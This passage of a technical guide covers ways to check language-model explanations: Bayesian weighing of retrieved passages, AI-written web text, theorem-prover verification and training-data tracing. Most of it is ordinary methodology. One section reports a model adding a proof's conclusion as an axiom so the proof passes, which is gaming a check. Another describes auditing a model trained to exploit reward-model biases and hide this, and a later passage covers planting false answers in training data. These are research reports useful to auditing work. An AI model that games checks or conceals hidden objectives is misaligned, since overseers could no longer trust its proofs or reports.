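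In this example, an empty result is stronger evidence than a supporting passage. It lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.21 because the search rarely misses support for a true claim. If a search reported support for 20 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, a supporting passage would have the same likelihood ratio of 2, but an empty result would lower the probability only to 0.57.

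A hand-checked sample of the model's claims can provide the starting figure, and running claims known to be false through the same search can provide the false-support rate. Both support rates have to describe the whole procedure, including the judge's errors and any repeated attempts. Suppose a checker rewords the query until something supports the claim, up to five times, and each attempt independently has the rates above. Then 95 per cent of false claims will find support, the likelihood ratio will fall to about 1.05, and finding support will raise the probability only from 0.60 to 0.61.

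### Copies and shared errors

A second supporting passage has its own likelihood ratio, which must take the first into account:

P(*S*₂ | *T*, *S*₁) / P(*S*₂ | *F*, *S*₁).

If the two passages are independent given whether the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is again 0.90/0.45 = 2. The odds rise from 3 to 6, and the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

If the second passage is a copy of the first, it supports the claim whenever the first does, whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3. In the table, the 54 true claims and 18 false claims with support all gain a second passage, so the share that are true is still 54 out of 72. A checker who found one passage and four copies, and treated all five as independent, would multiply the original odds by 2 five times and get a probability of 0.98.

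Many cases fall between a certain copy and a fully independent passage. If the second passage is equally likely to be a copy or independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 1.31, and the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

Passages can come from the same source without sharing any wording. Two handbooks may take a value from the same old measurement, and ten news stories may rest on one press release. To find where each passage got its information, a checker can follow citations back and look for identical figures or mistakes, then count each origin once.

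A judge can also make the same error on passages with separate origins. Suppose ten laboratories each publish the heat capacity of steel and wood by volume, and the judge mistakes heat per cubic centimetre for heat per gram. The ten "supports" labels for claim (b) all come from the same misreading, so they are not independent even though the measurements are.

### Text that a similar model wrote

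A web page that supports a model's explanation may itself be the output of a similar model. Models trained on much the same text can share mistakes, so such a page provides little independent support. Finding a page also adds little reason to believe a claim if the model learned the claim from that page during training.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6 per cent on the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as large platforms and major institutions, and 27.5 per cent on the least central, such as small-business sites.

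Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also used Common Crawl but found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. A likely reason for the gap is that Bestvater's team counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay's team corrected for the detectors' errors, including AI text the detectors missed. Language does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. Visokay's team also dealt with dependent evidence by leaving out of the estimate one detector whose errors were too closely tied to another's.

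The lower figure also covers many old pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In their 2026 samples, about 10 per cent of pages on .com sites showed such signs, compared with 4.6 per cent on .org sites and about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov sites.

A search may return more AI-generated text than its share of the corpus would suggest. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with AI-generated versions that have the same meaning. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on search queries with relevant passages marked. On every dataset, all five favoured the AI versions on average, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.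 The other eight had no consistent preference.

The size of the effect varies widely. Across the five retrievers, AI versions took 51 to 53 per cent of the first five places on a set of scientific claims and 54 to 66 per cent on a set of climate claims, with higher places given more weight.

Training seems to cause retrievers' bias toward AI-generated text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries with relevant passages marked. One retriever, Contriever, favoured human text before this training and AI text after it on both datasets they used.

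The reason for the shift is less clear. Huang and colleagues point out that passages marked as relevant and AI text both tend to be more fluent, meaning that a language model can predict their words more easily. But in their data, this predictability was very weakly related to a passage's score. When Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers themselves, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Fluency may be one of several surface features that the retrievers learn. Huang's team reduced the preference by balancing such features in the training data, and also by removing the matching component from the finished vectors.

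These studies measure how much AI text there is and how highly it ranks, not how often it repeats a particular model's mistakes. In the Bayesian example, such repetition would raise the false-support rate. If the rate rose from 45 to 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the probability after finding support would fall from 0.75 to 0.69.

A detector of AI-generated text is a poor way to screen single passages, because it can misclassify any one of them even when its totals are accurate. For facts that don't change, such as the specific heat capacity of steel, a checker loses almost nothing by searching only pages archived before late 2022. Those pages can't cover recent events, so it is better to trace claims about them to an original measurement, document or named witness.

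## Using retrieved passages as axioms in a proof

A retrieved passage can also serve as an axiom in a proof. A successful proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, without using degrees of belief. What we can conclude about an explanation from the proof depends on where the axioms came from.

The condition for a proof is the one that defined sufficiency earlier,

*P* ∪ *E* ⊨ *h*,

except that *E* can now hold axioms from any source. *P* holds the premises, the facts that the question supplies, such as that a steel spoon and a wooden spoon stand in the same soup. The hypothesis *h* is the answer written as a statement, and the formula as a whole means that *P* and *E* together entail *h*.

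If *E* holds the explanation's own sentences, a proof shows that the explanation is sufficient. If *E* holds retrieved passages instead, a proof shows that the answer follows from the corpus, even if the explanation is nonsense. Neither proof shows that the axioms are true, but if a proof reaches a conclusion known to be false, at least one premise or axiom must be false.

### Proving the answer from the explanation

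Explanation-Refiner, the system that Quan and colleagues built in 2024, puts the explanation's sentences in *E* and works in a loop:

1. A language model translates every sentence into logic. It treats each verb as an event with participants, so "a woman is playing the violin" becomes Woman(*x*) ∧ Violin(*y*) ∧ Playing(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ Patient(*e*, *y*). The theorem prover Isabelle reports syntax errors, and the model corrects them.
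2. The model drafts a proof, and Isabelle checks it step by step.
3. If the proof fails, the system finds the first failed step and the axioms behind it.
4. The system deletes irrelevant sentences, and the model uses the error to rewrite the explanation. The loop then starts again, for up to ten rounds.

Its successor, Faithful-Refiner, appeared in May 2025 in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues). The system parses each sentence's grammar before translating it, checks words like "all" and "some" against common knowledge, tests the axioms for contradictions, and runs several automated provers before asking the model for a proof. The table gives the percentage of each dataset's 100 explanations that passed before and after revision.

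| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4 | Explanation-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 | Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, everyday scenes | 1 | 36 → 84 | 25 → 69 | 41 → 95 |
| QASC, school science | usually 2 | 12 → 55 | 4 → 38 | 17 → 90 |
| WorldTree, school science | 1 to 16 | 2 → 37 | 3 → 31 | 7 → 73 |

Results depend heavily on how specific the feedback is. When Faithful-Refiner's feedback to GPT-4o showed only whether the proof had succeeded, the final result on WorldTree fell from 56 to 17 per cent. The choice of model for the translation also matters. In the 2024 experiments, using GPT-4 for the translation alone raised Llama 2's result on e-SNLI from 7 to 65 per cent.

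The first number in each pair is the relevant one for checking a model's explanation, because the second is for text the loop has rewritten. The rewritten text can still show what the original left out.

People who read the revised explanations from 2024 found false sentences in about 2 per cent of those from QASC and in none from the other two datasets. One was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. However, the loop started from explanations that people wrote for correct answers. If the answer is false, the easiest way to complete the proof may be to add a false sentence, such as the earlier premise that animals have six legs.

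The success rate can also rise while the translations get worse. When the 2025 team removed the check on "all" and "some", DeepSeek-V3's success rate on QASC rose from 90 to 93 per cent, but the share of translations with quantifier errors in a manually inspected sample rose from 25 to 35 per cent. Isabelle cannot detect these errors, because a statement such as "all animals are mammals" is logically acceptable as an axiom even though it is false.

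The logic itself also contains assumptions. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) extends Faithful-Refiner so that a user can choose the logic. In ordinary first-order logic, "you must submit the assignment" does not entail "you may submit the assignment" without an extra axiom. A logic called KD, which has symbols for obligation and permission, has this step built in. On 103 problems, many of them from medical ethics, GPT-4o reached its highest success rate, 78 per cent, with KD. First-order logic did better on common-sense problems. A rule built into the logic will not appear in the list of axioms, so a report of a proof should also name the logic.

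### Retrieving facts before writing the explanation

*PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines retrieval with this kind of proof. The system retrieves statements from a knowledge base and gives them to a language model, which writes an explanation. Isabelle or the logic programming language Prolog then tests whether the conclusion follows.

In one example, the premise is that an infant is in a crib and crying, and the hypothesis is that a baby is unhappy. The first explanation is only that a crying infant can be assumed to be unhappy. The proof fails because nothing connects "infant" with "baby". In the next round, the model adds that an infant is a type of baby, and the proof succeeds.

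PEIRCE falls between the two kinds of proof. Its explanations draw on retrieved text, but its axioms are sentences the model wrote, and the model may have changed a retrieved statement or added a new one. A checker still has to match each axiom to a passage that entails it before claiming that the answer follows from the corpus.

PEIRCE can also score an explanation without a proof. It counts the new concepts in the explanation, measures how strongly each "if" clause supports its "then" clause, and checks for hedging words such as "might". For a cat that chased a bird, the explanation that the bird flew away scores better than the one that it caught a worm. The scores help to choose between rival explanations, but a short, confident explanation can still be false.

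### Searching backwards from the answer

A system can also start from the answer and search for corpus statements that prove it. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, do this with WorldTree's collection of about 9,000 science facts. The system turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a hypothesis and tries to prove it:

1. It retrieves facts close to the hypothesis and checks whether one of them entails it. If so, that branch of the proof is complete.
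2. If not, a language model proposes pairs of simpler statements that would together entail the hypothesis. For some pairs, the first statement is a retrieved fact and the model writes only the second.
3. Entailment classifiers discard pairs that do not support the hypothesis.
4. The system treats each remaining statement that is not already a corpus fact as a new hypothesis and starts again, up to five levels deep.

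The result is a tree with the answer at the root and statements supported by the corpus or the question at the leaves. Each tree's score is the score of its weakest step, and the system chooses the answer option whose tree scores highest.

NELLIE answered 71.4 per cent of the questions correctly on each of two test sets. The largest version of Entailer, which accepts a premise when its own model classifies it as true, scored 73.2 per cent on both, using a model nearly four times as large as NELLIE's. Requiring support from a corpus therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. In a sample of 50 trees for correct answers, 39 had no reasoning errors, and most of the others had a gap at one step.

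The trees for wrong answers show how true statements can appear to support a false one:

- Planting trees is a human activity, and human activity can harm an ecosystem, so planting a tree will harm an ecosystem. The second fact is about some human activities, not all of them.
- A saw is used for cutting wood, and seeing requires light, so cutting wood with a saw requires light. The system confused the tool with the past tense of "see".

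A theorem prover would reject both arguments if the translation preserved "can" and the two meanings of "saw". NELLIE accepts them because its steps depend on classifiers, which can misclassify a resemblance as an entailment. Its proof trees are therefore weaker than proofs in Isabelle, though they are easier to read and need no translation into logic.

NELLIE most often failed because it found no proof of the correct option. On another set of questions, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points when the team added missing everyday facts, such as "a suit of armour is made of metal". Failing to find a proof, like getting no search results, is therefore weak evidence against an answer.

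### Turning passages into a program

*NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, August 2026) describes a system that turns each retrieved passage into a small Prolog program of facts and rules. Prolog answers a question by searching for rules that lead to an answer. Because each passage has its own program, a reader can trace every rule in an answer to the text it came from.

One passage, from the British government's website, concerns a tax allowance. People who do not claim marriage allowance, and who were born before 6 April 1935 or have a partner who was, may be able to claim married couple's allowance. The program contains a rule of this form:

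`eligible :- claims_marriage_allowance(false), born_before_6_april_1935(true).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The two facts about the user aren't in the passage, so the system asks the user for them. If the user doesn't know one, the system runs the program with both possible values. If the results differ, it reports that it needs more information.

NeSy-RAG answered 61.1 per cent of 8,276 test questions correctly. A system that used the same language model without Prolog, and could also ask follow-up questions, answered 42.8 per cent correctly. The difference was largest where essential information was missing. NeSy-RAG recognised that it was missing in 61 per cent of these cases, and the other system in 19 per cent. NeSy-RAG failed in 2.2 per cent of runs because its Prolog code was invalid.

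The example program also contains a rule that the passage does not state. It declares users *not* eligible if they claim marriage allowance or if neither partner was born before the date. The passage describes who may be able to claim but does not say that nobody else can. Gann and Gertz's prompt tells the model to write a negative version of every rule, which makes this mistake more likely. The extra rule may well be correct in law, but it needs its own source, because a rule can be traced to a passage that does not support it.

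### Adding the model's own sentences to the corpus

A corpus often lacks facts that are too obvious to write down. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, filled such gaps with sentences from a language model. They use "microtheory" to mean a set of statements that capture what a model treats as true about a topic.

GPT-4 wrote facts to support the answers to 854 school science questions. Filtering out sentences about particular situations left 20,561 facts, and removing near-duplicates and redundant statements reduced these to 8,722. Smaller sets of up to 1,000 were also made by choosing facts that helped prove many answers.

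An entailment system then tried to build a complete tree for each correct answer to new questions on the same topics. It succeeded for 84 per cent of them with Wikipedia alone and 92 per cent with all of GPT-4's facts added. Accuracy at choosing the right option rose from 69 to 78 per cent. In medicine, where questions more often depend on isolated facts, the added sentences did not clearly increase the share of answers with complete trees.

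About 75 per cent of the supporting statements in the science trees came from GPT-4. This figure probably overstates how much the system needed GPT-4, because when the system found several trees for an answer, the team counted the one with the most GPT-4 statements.

Sentences that a model writes can arguably count as evidence for what the model says. Weir and colleagues call a microtheory a "verifiable window into the model's knowledge". It turns hidden assumptions into sentences that a person can check once and reuse across many questions. GPT-4 wrote the facts for one set of questions and those facts helped answer another set, so it did not simply invent a reason for each test answer. The gain in accuracy also suggests that the facts favoured right answers over wrong ones.

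Support from a corpus that the model helped write can be circular. If a model believes claim (b), that steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood, it may write that sentence into the corpus. A later search would then find perfect support for the claim, all of it from the model being examined. The better accuracy shows that the sentences were useful on average, but not that any particular one is true. Two senior medical students rated sentences from the medical microtheories, but for how useful each would be for an exam rather than whether it was true.

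The objection is decisive if the aim is to check whether a claim is true, because a model's sentence adds almost nothing to its own credibility until an independent passage supports it. The sentences are still useful for finding out what the model asserts or what its explanation leaves unsaid. Each can also be used as a query to look for the same fact elsewhere. A checker who adds them to a corpus should label them and report the results with and without them, as Weir and colleagues do in reporting both 84 and 92 per cent.

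### The spoon explanation as a proof

The spoon explanation has three claims: (a) steel conducts heat far better than wood, (b) steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood, and (c) heat therefore reaches the steel handle sooner. Let *s* be the steel spoon's handle and *w* the wooden spoon's handle. For a handle *x*, let *k*(*x*) be the conductivity of its material, *c*(*x*) the heat capacity per gram, *C*(*x*) the heat capacity per unit volume, α(*x*) the thermal diffusivity, and *t*(*x*) the time the handle takes to warm. The premises are that the handles have the same shape and the spoons stand in the same soup. The hypothesis is *t*(*s*) < *t*(*w*).

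| Axiom | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | *k*(*s*) > 100*k*(*w*) | Claim (a), with a number for "far better" |
| A2 | *C*(*s*) < 3*C*(*w*) | Retrieved table of constants |
| A3 | α(*x*) = *k*(*x*)/*C*(*x*) | Retrieved definition |
| A4 | If α(*x*) > α(*y*), then *t*(*x*) < *t*(*y*) | Retrieved rule for handles of the same shape in the same soup, ignoring heat lost to the air |
| A5 | *k*(*x*) > 0 and *C*(*x*) > 0 | Usually left unsaid |
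| B | *c*(*s*) > *c*(*w*) | Claim (b) |

Claim (c) is missing from the table because it is the hypothesis itself. With (c) among the axioms, the proof would succeed at once and show nothing. The proof runs as follows:

1. By A3, α(*s*) = *k*(*s*)/*C*(*s*).
2. By A1, A2 and A5, this is more than 100*k*(*w*)/(3*C*(*w*)), which by A3 is about 33α(*w*).
3. So α(*s*) > α(*w*), and by A4, *t*(*s*) < *t*(*w*).

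Claim (a) and the retrieved axioms therefore together imply the answer, though (a) alone does not. If a checker replaces A1 with the conductivities from the table, 45 for steel and at most 0.14 for wood, the answer follows from the corpus without the explanation.

The proof never uses B, because it needs an upper limit on steel's heat capacity and B gives only a lower limit. A prover would reach the same conclusion with B, without it or with its opposite. Faithful-Refiner keeps only the sentences that a proof uses, so it would drop claim (b) without finding it false. Like RARR's edits, this would hide the model's mistake from a reader.

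Testing claim (b) requires a separate proof, with the claim's negation as the hypothesis. From the retrieved values *c*(*s*) = 0.50 and *c*(*w*) = 2.4, a prover can derive that *c*(*s*) is not greater than *c*(*w*). A checker should run such a test for every claim in an explanation, including those that the main proof does not use.

### Conflicting passages prove anything

Suppose a search returns a handbook that gives wood the higher specific heat capacity and a web page that gives it to steel. If both passages become axioms, a prover can derive any statement at all. For example:

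1. Steel has the higher specific heat capacity (from the web page).
2. So either steel has the higher specific heat capacity or the wooden handle warms first. An "or" statement is true if either part is.
3. Steel does not have the higher specific heat capacity (from the handbook).
4. So the wooden handle warms first.

If the retrieved passages used as axioms contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A single bad passage can therefore make every proof useless, including proofs about other subjects.

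Faithful-Refiner checks whether the premises and axioms contradict each other by replacing the hypothesis with "False" and running the prover. If the prover proves "False", they do, and the axioms used in the proof show where the conflict lies. The checker can then compare the sources and scope of the passages behind those axioms, and try the main proof with each side of the conflict separately. If the prover finds no contradiction, it may have run out of time before reaching one.

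Contradictions also occur in text people have prepared for logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, April 2026) uses 203 problems from FOLIO, a dataset of logical reasoning problems. Seven of them turned out to have contradictory premises, and models had proved both the conclusion and its negation.

Some conflicts come from the translation. If a translator uses the name "HeatCapacity" for both heat per cubic centimetre and heat per gram, the passage about cubic centimetres will contradict the table of constants, although both are true. If the search returned that passage without the table, using one name for both quantities would produce a proof of claim (b).

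In Prolog programs like those in NeSy-RAG, a contradiction does not make every statement provable, because Prolog treats `eligible` and `not_eligible` as two unrelated names. If one passage's program proves the first and another's proves the second, Prolog raises no error. A checker that queries only one of them will miss the conflict, so it is worth querying both.

### Do models cheat when they translate?

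A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could make the proof succeed by changing the axioms. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, which they define as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof when a faithful translation would not. The term applies whether or not the model intended this result.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted 303 logic problems, including 203 from FOLIO, using the proof assistant Lean. In the first set of tests, each model wrote the axioms and the proof together. In some runs it could choose its answer, while in others it had to either prove a given answer, right or wrong, or report failure. Some prompts for the given-answer runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

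Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these tests. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove the given answer. The team had another model classify 124 wrong answers, and 95 came from faithful translations. Unfaithful translations made up 35 per cent of the errors after the hint and 16 per cent without it, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

The results changed when the team split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, then was given its own translation and told to write a proof without changing the axioms. In 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms 107 times. In 59 of the 105 cases the team examined, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom once, and its errors came mainly from the translation stage.

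In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that Tokyo hosted those games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion, and answered "true".

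Comparing the axioms before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's error, because DeepSeek-R1's axioms never changed. The model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed that error. Separating translation from proof may encourage additions, since a model that notices a gap during the proof cannot go back and repair its translation. When a proof lacks a fact like the one about Tokyo, the proper remedy is to search for a passage that states it.

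### Checking the axioms

Five checks are largely mechanical:

1. Link every axiom to the sentence it translates, and reject any axiom that has none. The prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) forbids the model to add "any other axioms or bridge rules" and warns that a check will follow. Unstated facts such as A5 should have their own label.
2. Fix the list of axioms before the proof begins, and compare it with the list afterwards.
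3. Try to prove the hypothesis from each axiom alone. If one is enough, it may be the conclusion in other words.
4. Try to prove "False", and also the opposite of the hypothesis.
5. Remove the axioms one at a time and run the proof again, to see which ones the answer depends on.

None of these shows whether an axiom means the same as its passage. According to *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), earlier work often judged a translation by whether the code ran or a later proof succeeded, and a mistranslation can pass both tests. One alternative is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original, but the second translation can repeat the first one's mistake.

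*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a model's formula against the original sentence without using a language model as the judge. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the formulas that the sentence could mean. For instance, "Every student read a book" has one reading in which they all read the same book and another in which they may have read different ones. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these readings. If the system cannot complete the analysis, it gives no verdict.

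FOL-Proof correctly judged all 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, where half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. The best of the language models that Clark and Katz used as judges accepted 99 per cent of the correct formulas but caught only half of the errors. These models were small, and stronger ones might do better.

FOL-Proof leaves many problems unanswered. When Clark and Katz allowed a proof only if FOL-Proof had approved every sentence in the problem, all the answers were right, but they covered only 26, 57 and 70 per cent of the problems in three datasets. The system can also approve an unlikely reading, such as taking "some cats are not black" to mean that no cat is black. It does not support functions or equations, so it could not check an axiom like A3.

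Missing context makes translation harder still, and retrieved passages are usually short extracts. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), Feng, Mao and colleagues match each phrase of a statement with the part of the formula that represents it and judge each match separately. They also built a set of 146 items without the surrounding context and assumptions. Some were impossible to decide, and the model Astra recognised only 28 per cent of those. A passage that mentions "heat capacity" without a unit poses the same problem, so a translator should see the text around it.

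For an explanation as short as the one about spoons, a person who can read the formulas should compare each axiom with its passage. They can use the scope checklist for judging passages, and also check that the axiom keeps the passage's "all" or "some" and doesn't reverse any "if" statement.

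## Checking explanations of a model's internal workings against text

Retrieved passages can show that claim (b) is false, and a proof can show that the answer doesn't need it, but neither shows whether the model relied on it. Checking this requires the two kinds of text connected to the model, its training data and passages paired with the activations they produced.

### Why a model answered in Russian

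Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders in May 2026. In these, one copy of a model describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be attending to at the end of each. The team trained both copies on these guesses before the main training.

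In one of the conversations in which an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the user's mention of vodka does not seem to have been the trigger. The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The team then searched the descriptions of five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish for references to languages. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared long before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the descriptions were not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

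The references were so persistent, and so often came before any plausible cue, that the team suspected the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the original language from slight traces in the English. The team later found training data like this.

Finding these pairs is good evidence because the guess was specific and came before the search, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common such pairs are. If one in five comparable datasets contained some regardless of how their models behaved, the likelihood ratio would be about 5. If nine in ten did, the ratio would be about 1.1, and finding the pairs would be very weak evidence.

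Anthropic's summary for general readers refers to training data that "caused" the switching, while the paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. To test whether the faulty pairs caused the switching, the team could retrain the model twice from the same starting point, once without those pairs and once without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. If the switching stopped only in the first case, the faulty pairs were responsible.

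### An audit with a planted cause

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a model whose odd behaviour had a known origin. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

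An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had information about these biases as a known phenomenon. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the invented documents almost immediately. The autoencoder gave no benefit here.

Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and mostly searched there, away from the answer. The autoencoder did help these agents.

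Without any training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although it never appeared in the text used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so the information was already in its weights.

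The audit was easier to search by keyword than the language-switching case because the planted documents named the cause in plain words. In the language-switching case, a translated prompt looked like any other English prompt, so no obvious keyword would have found the faulty pairs. The descriptions were useful there because they suggested what to look for.

### Searching for exact matches

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, made this kind of search available to anyone who uses the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Their tool, OLMoTrace, compares a model's answer with 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words):

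1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, up to 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 450 tokens keeps at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and answer as the query.

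The tool measures how distinctive a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Three tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus give 10⁻⁶, and three that each make up a hundred-thousandth give 10⁻¹⁵, so the tool ranks the second stretch higher. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, which lets the program look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary.

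Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. Suppose an OLMo model gives the spoon explanation, and the tool finds "steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood" on a web page. The model may have learned the claim from that page, learned it from fifty reworded versions that an exact search cannot find, or put it together from a common phrase and a general association between metal and heat. In the last two cases, the page would still match even if removing it from the training data would have changed nothing.

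An OLMo model solved a competition math problem using a line that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The same line appears in its training data, but any model that can do the calculation might write it without having seen it. A match does show that the text was available to the model, which is useful to know when a phrase looks original.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the model

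The influence of a training passage is how much the model's output would change if the passage were left out of training. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every passage, so researchers estimate influence from gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its prediction of a text. If the gradients for a passage and an answer point in similar directions, training on the passage should make the answer more likely.

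Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a method of this kind called TrackStar. It scores a passage *z* for a question and answer *q* by

*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*z*)·*g*(*q*) / (‖*g*(*z*)‖‖*g*(*q*)‖),

where *g* is the gradient after compression and some statistical corrections. The formula is the same cosine that dense retrieval uses, but it compares effects on the model where dense retrieval compares meanings. The team applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. Even compressed, the gradients took up 87 terabytes.

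The team compared TrackStar with BM25 and a dense retriever called Gecko on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They used a classifier to judge whether any of the first ten passages each method retrieved stated the fact. They also gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer.

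| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the first ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Word matching was best at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact had less effect than those TrackStar retrieved (0.52 against 0.90 per cent).

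Many influential passages supported an answer indirectly. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other influential passages contained only one of the two names in the fact, and may simply have made the answer a more likely word. As models grew and trained on more text, the passages that influenced them overlapped more with those that stated the fact.

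A passage that taught a model a fact early in training may have little effect in an extra training step on the finished model, because the model has nothing left to learn from it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a more direct test with much smaller models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that supported the facts in question. The removed sentences named both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France, or just one if that entity was fairly rare.

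Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on 3,221 facts with good support in Wikipedia. The filtered model failed on 261 facts that the full model had learned, but it got some right that the full model had missed. Of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each lost fact, 19 per cent named both entities and 66 per cent named only one. The team trained each model once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

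*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result in Persian. The model still gave many of the facts correctly in Persian after every Persian sentence naming both the subject and the object of a fact was removed from the training data. Removing a similar amount of other text left accuracy almost unchanged, so the amount of text removed does not explain the larger drops caused by removing these sentences.

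For the spoon explanation, deleting one page that states claim (b) would therefore be a poor test of where the claim came from. A better test would remove all the text that might support the claim, including text about only one of the two materials, and compare the result with that of removing the same amount of text at random.

Researchers can also plant the cause, as in the audit. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a benchmark that takes facts about 20 entities and replaces the right answer with the same wrong one in half of each entity's training examples. It keeps only the test questions for which the trained model consistently gives the planted answer. The responsible examples are known in advance, so researchers can score a method for finding influential text against them. The same approach could test a method for tracing false claims before anyone uses it on a claim whose origin is unknown.

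### Comparing a description with the text behind it

The second kind of text is paired with the activations it produced. The simplest example is the text that produced the activation an autoencoder describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on ordinary passages, had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims, and checked the claims against the passage. For one passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

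*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about named entities and 24 per cent of its claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

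The post also reports an experiment on whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The experimenters trained two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from sensible guesses about the text, and the other from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. After training, the first recovered 70 per cent of the variation in the activations and the second 68 per cent, although only 0.7 per cent of the second's claims were true. Even the first autoencoder's share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training.

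One likely reason is that both kinds of description usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed for reconstruction. The Qwen autoencoders used far less data than Anthropic's and were much less accurate, so the figures may not apply to Anthropic's. They still show that a reconstruction score can't replace a check against the text.

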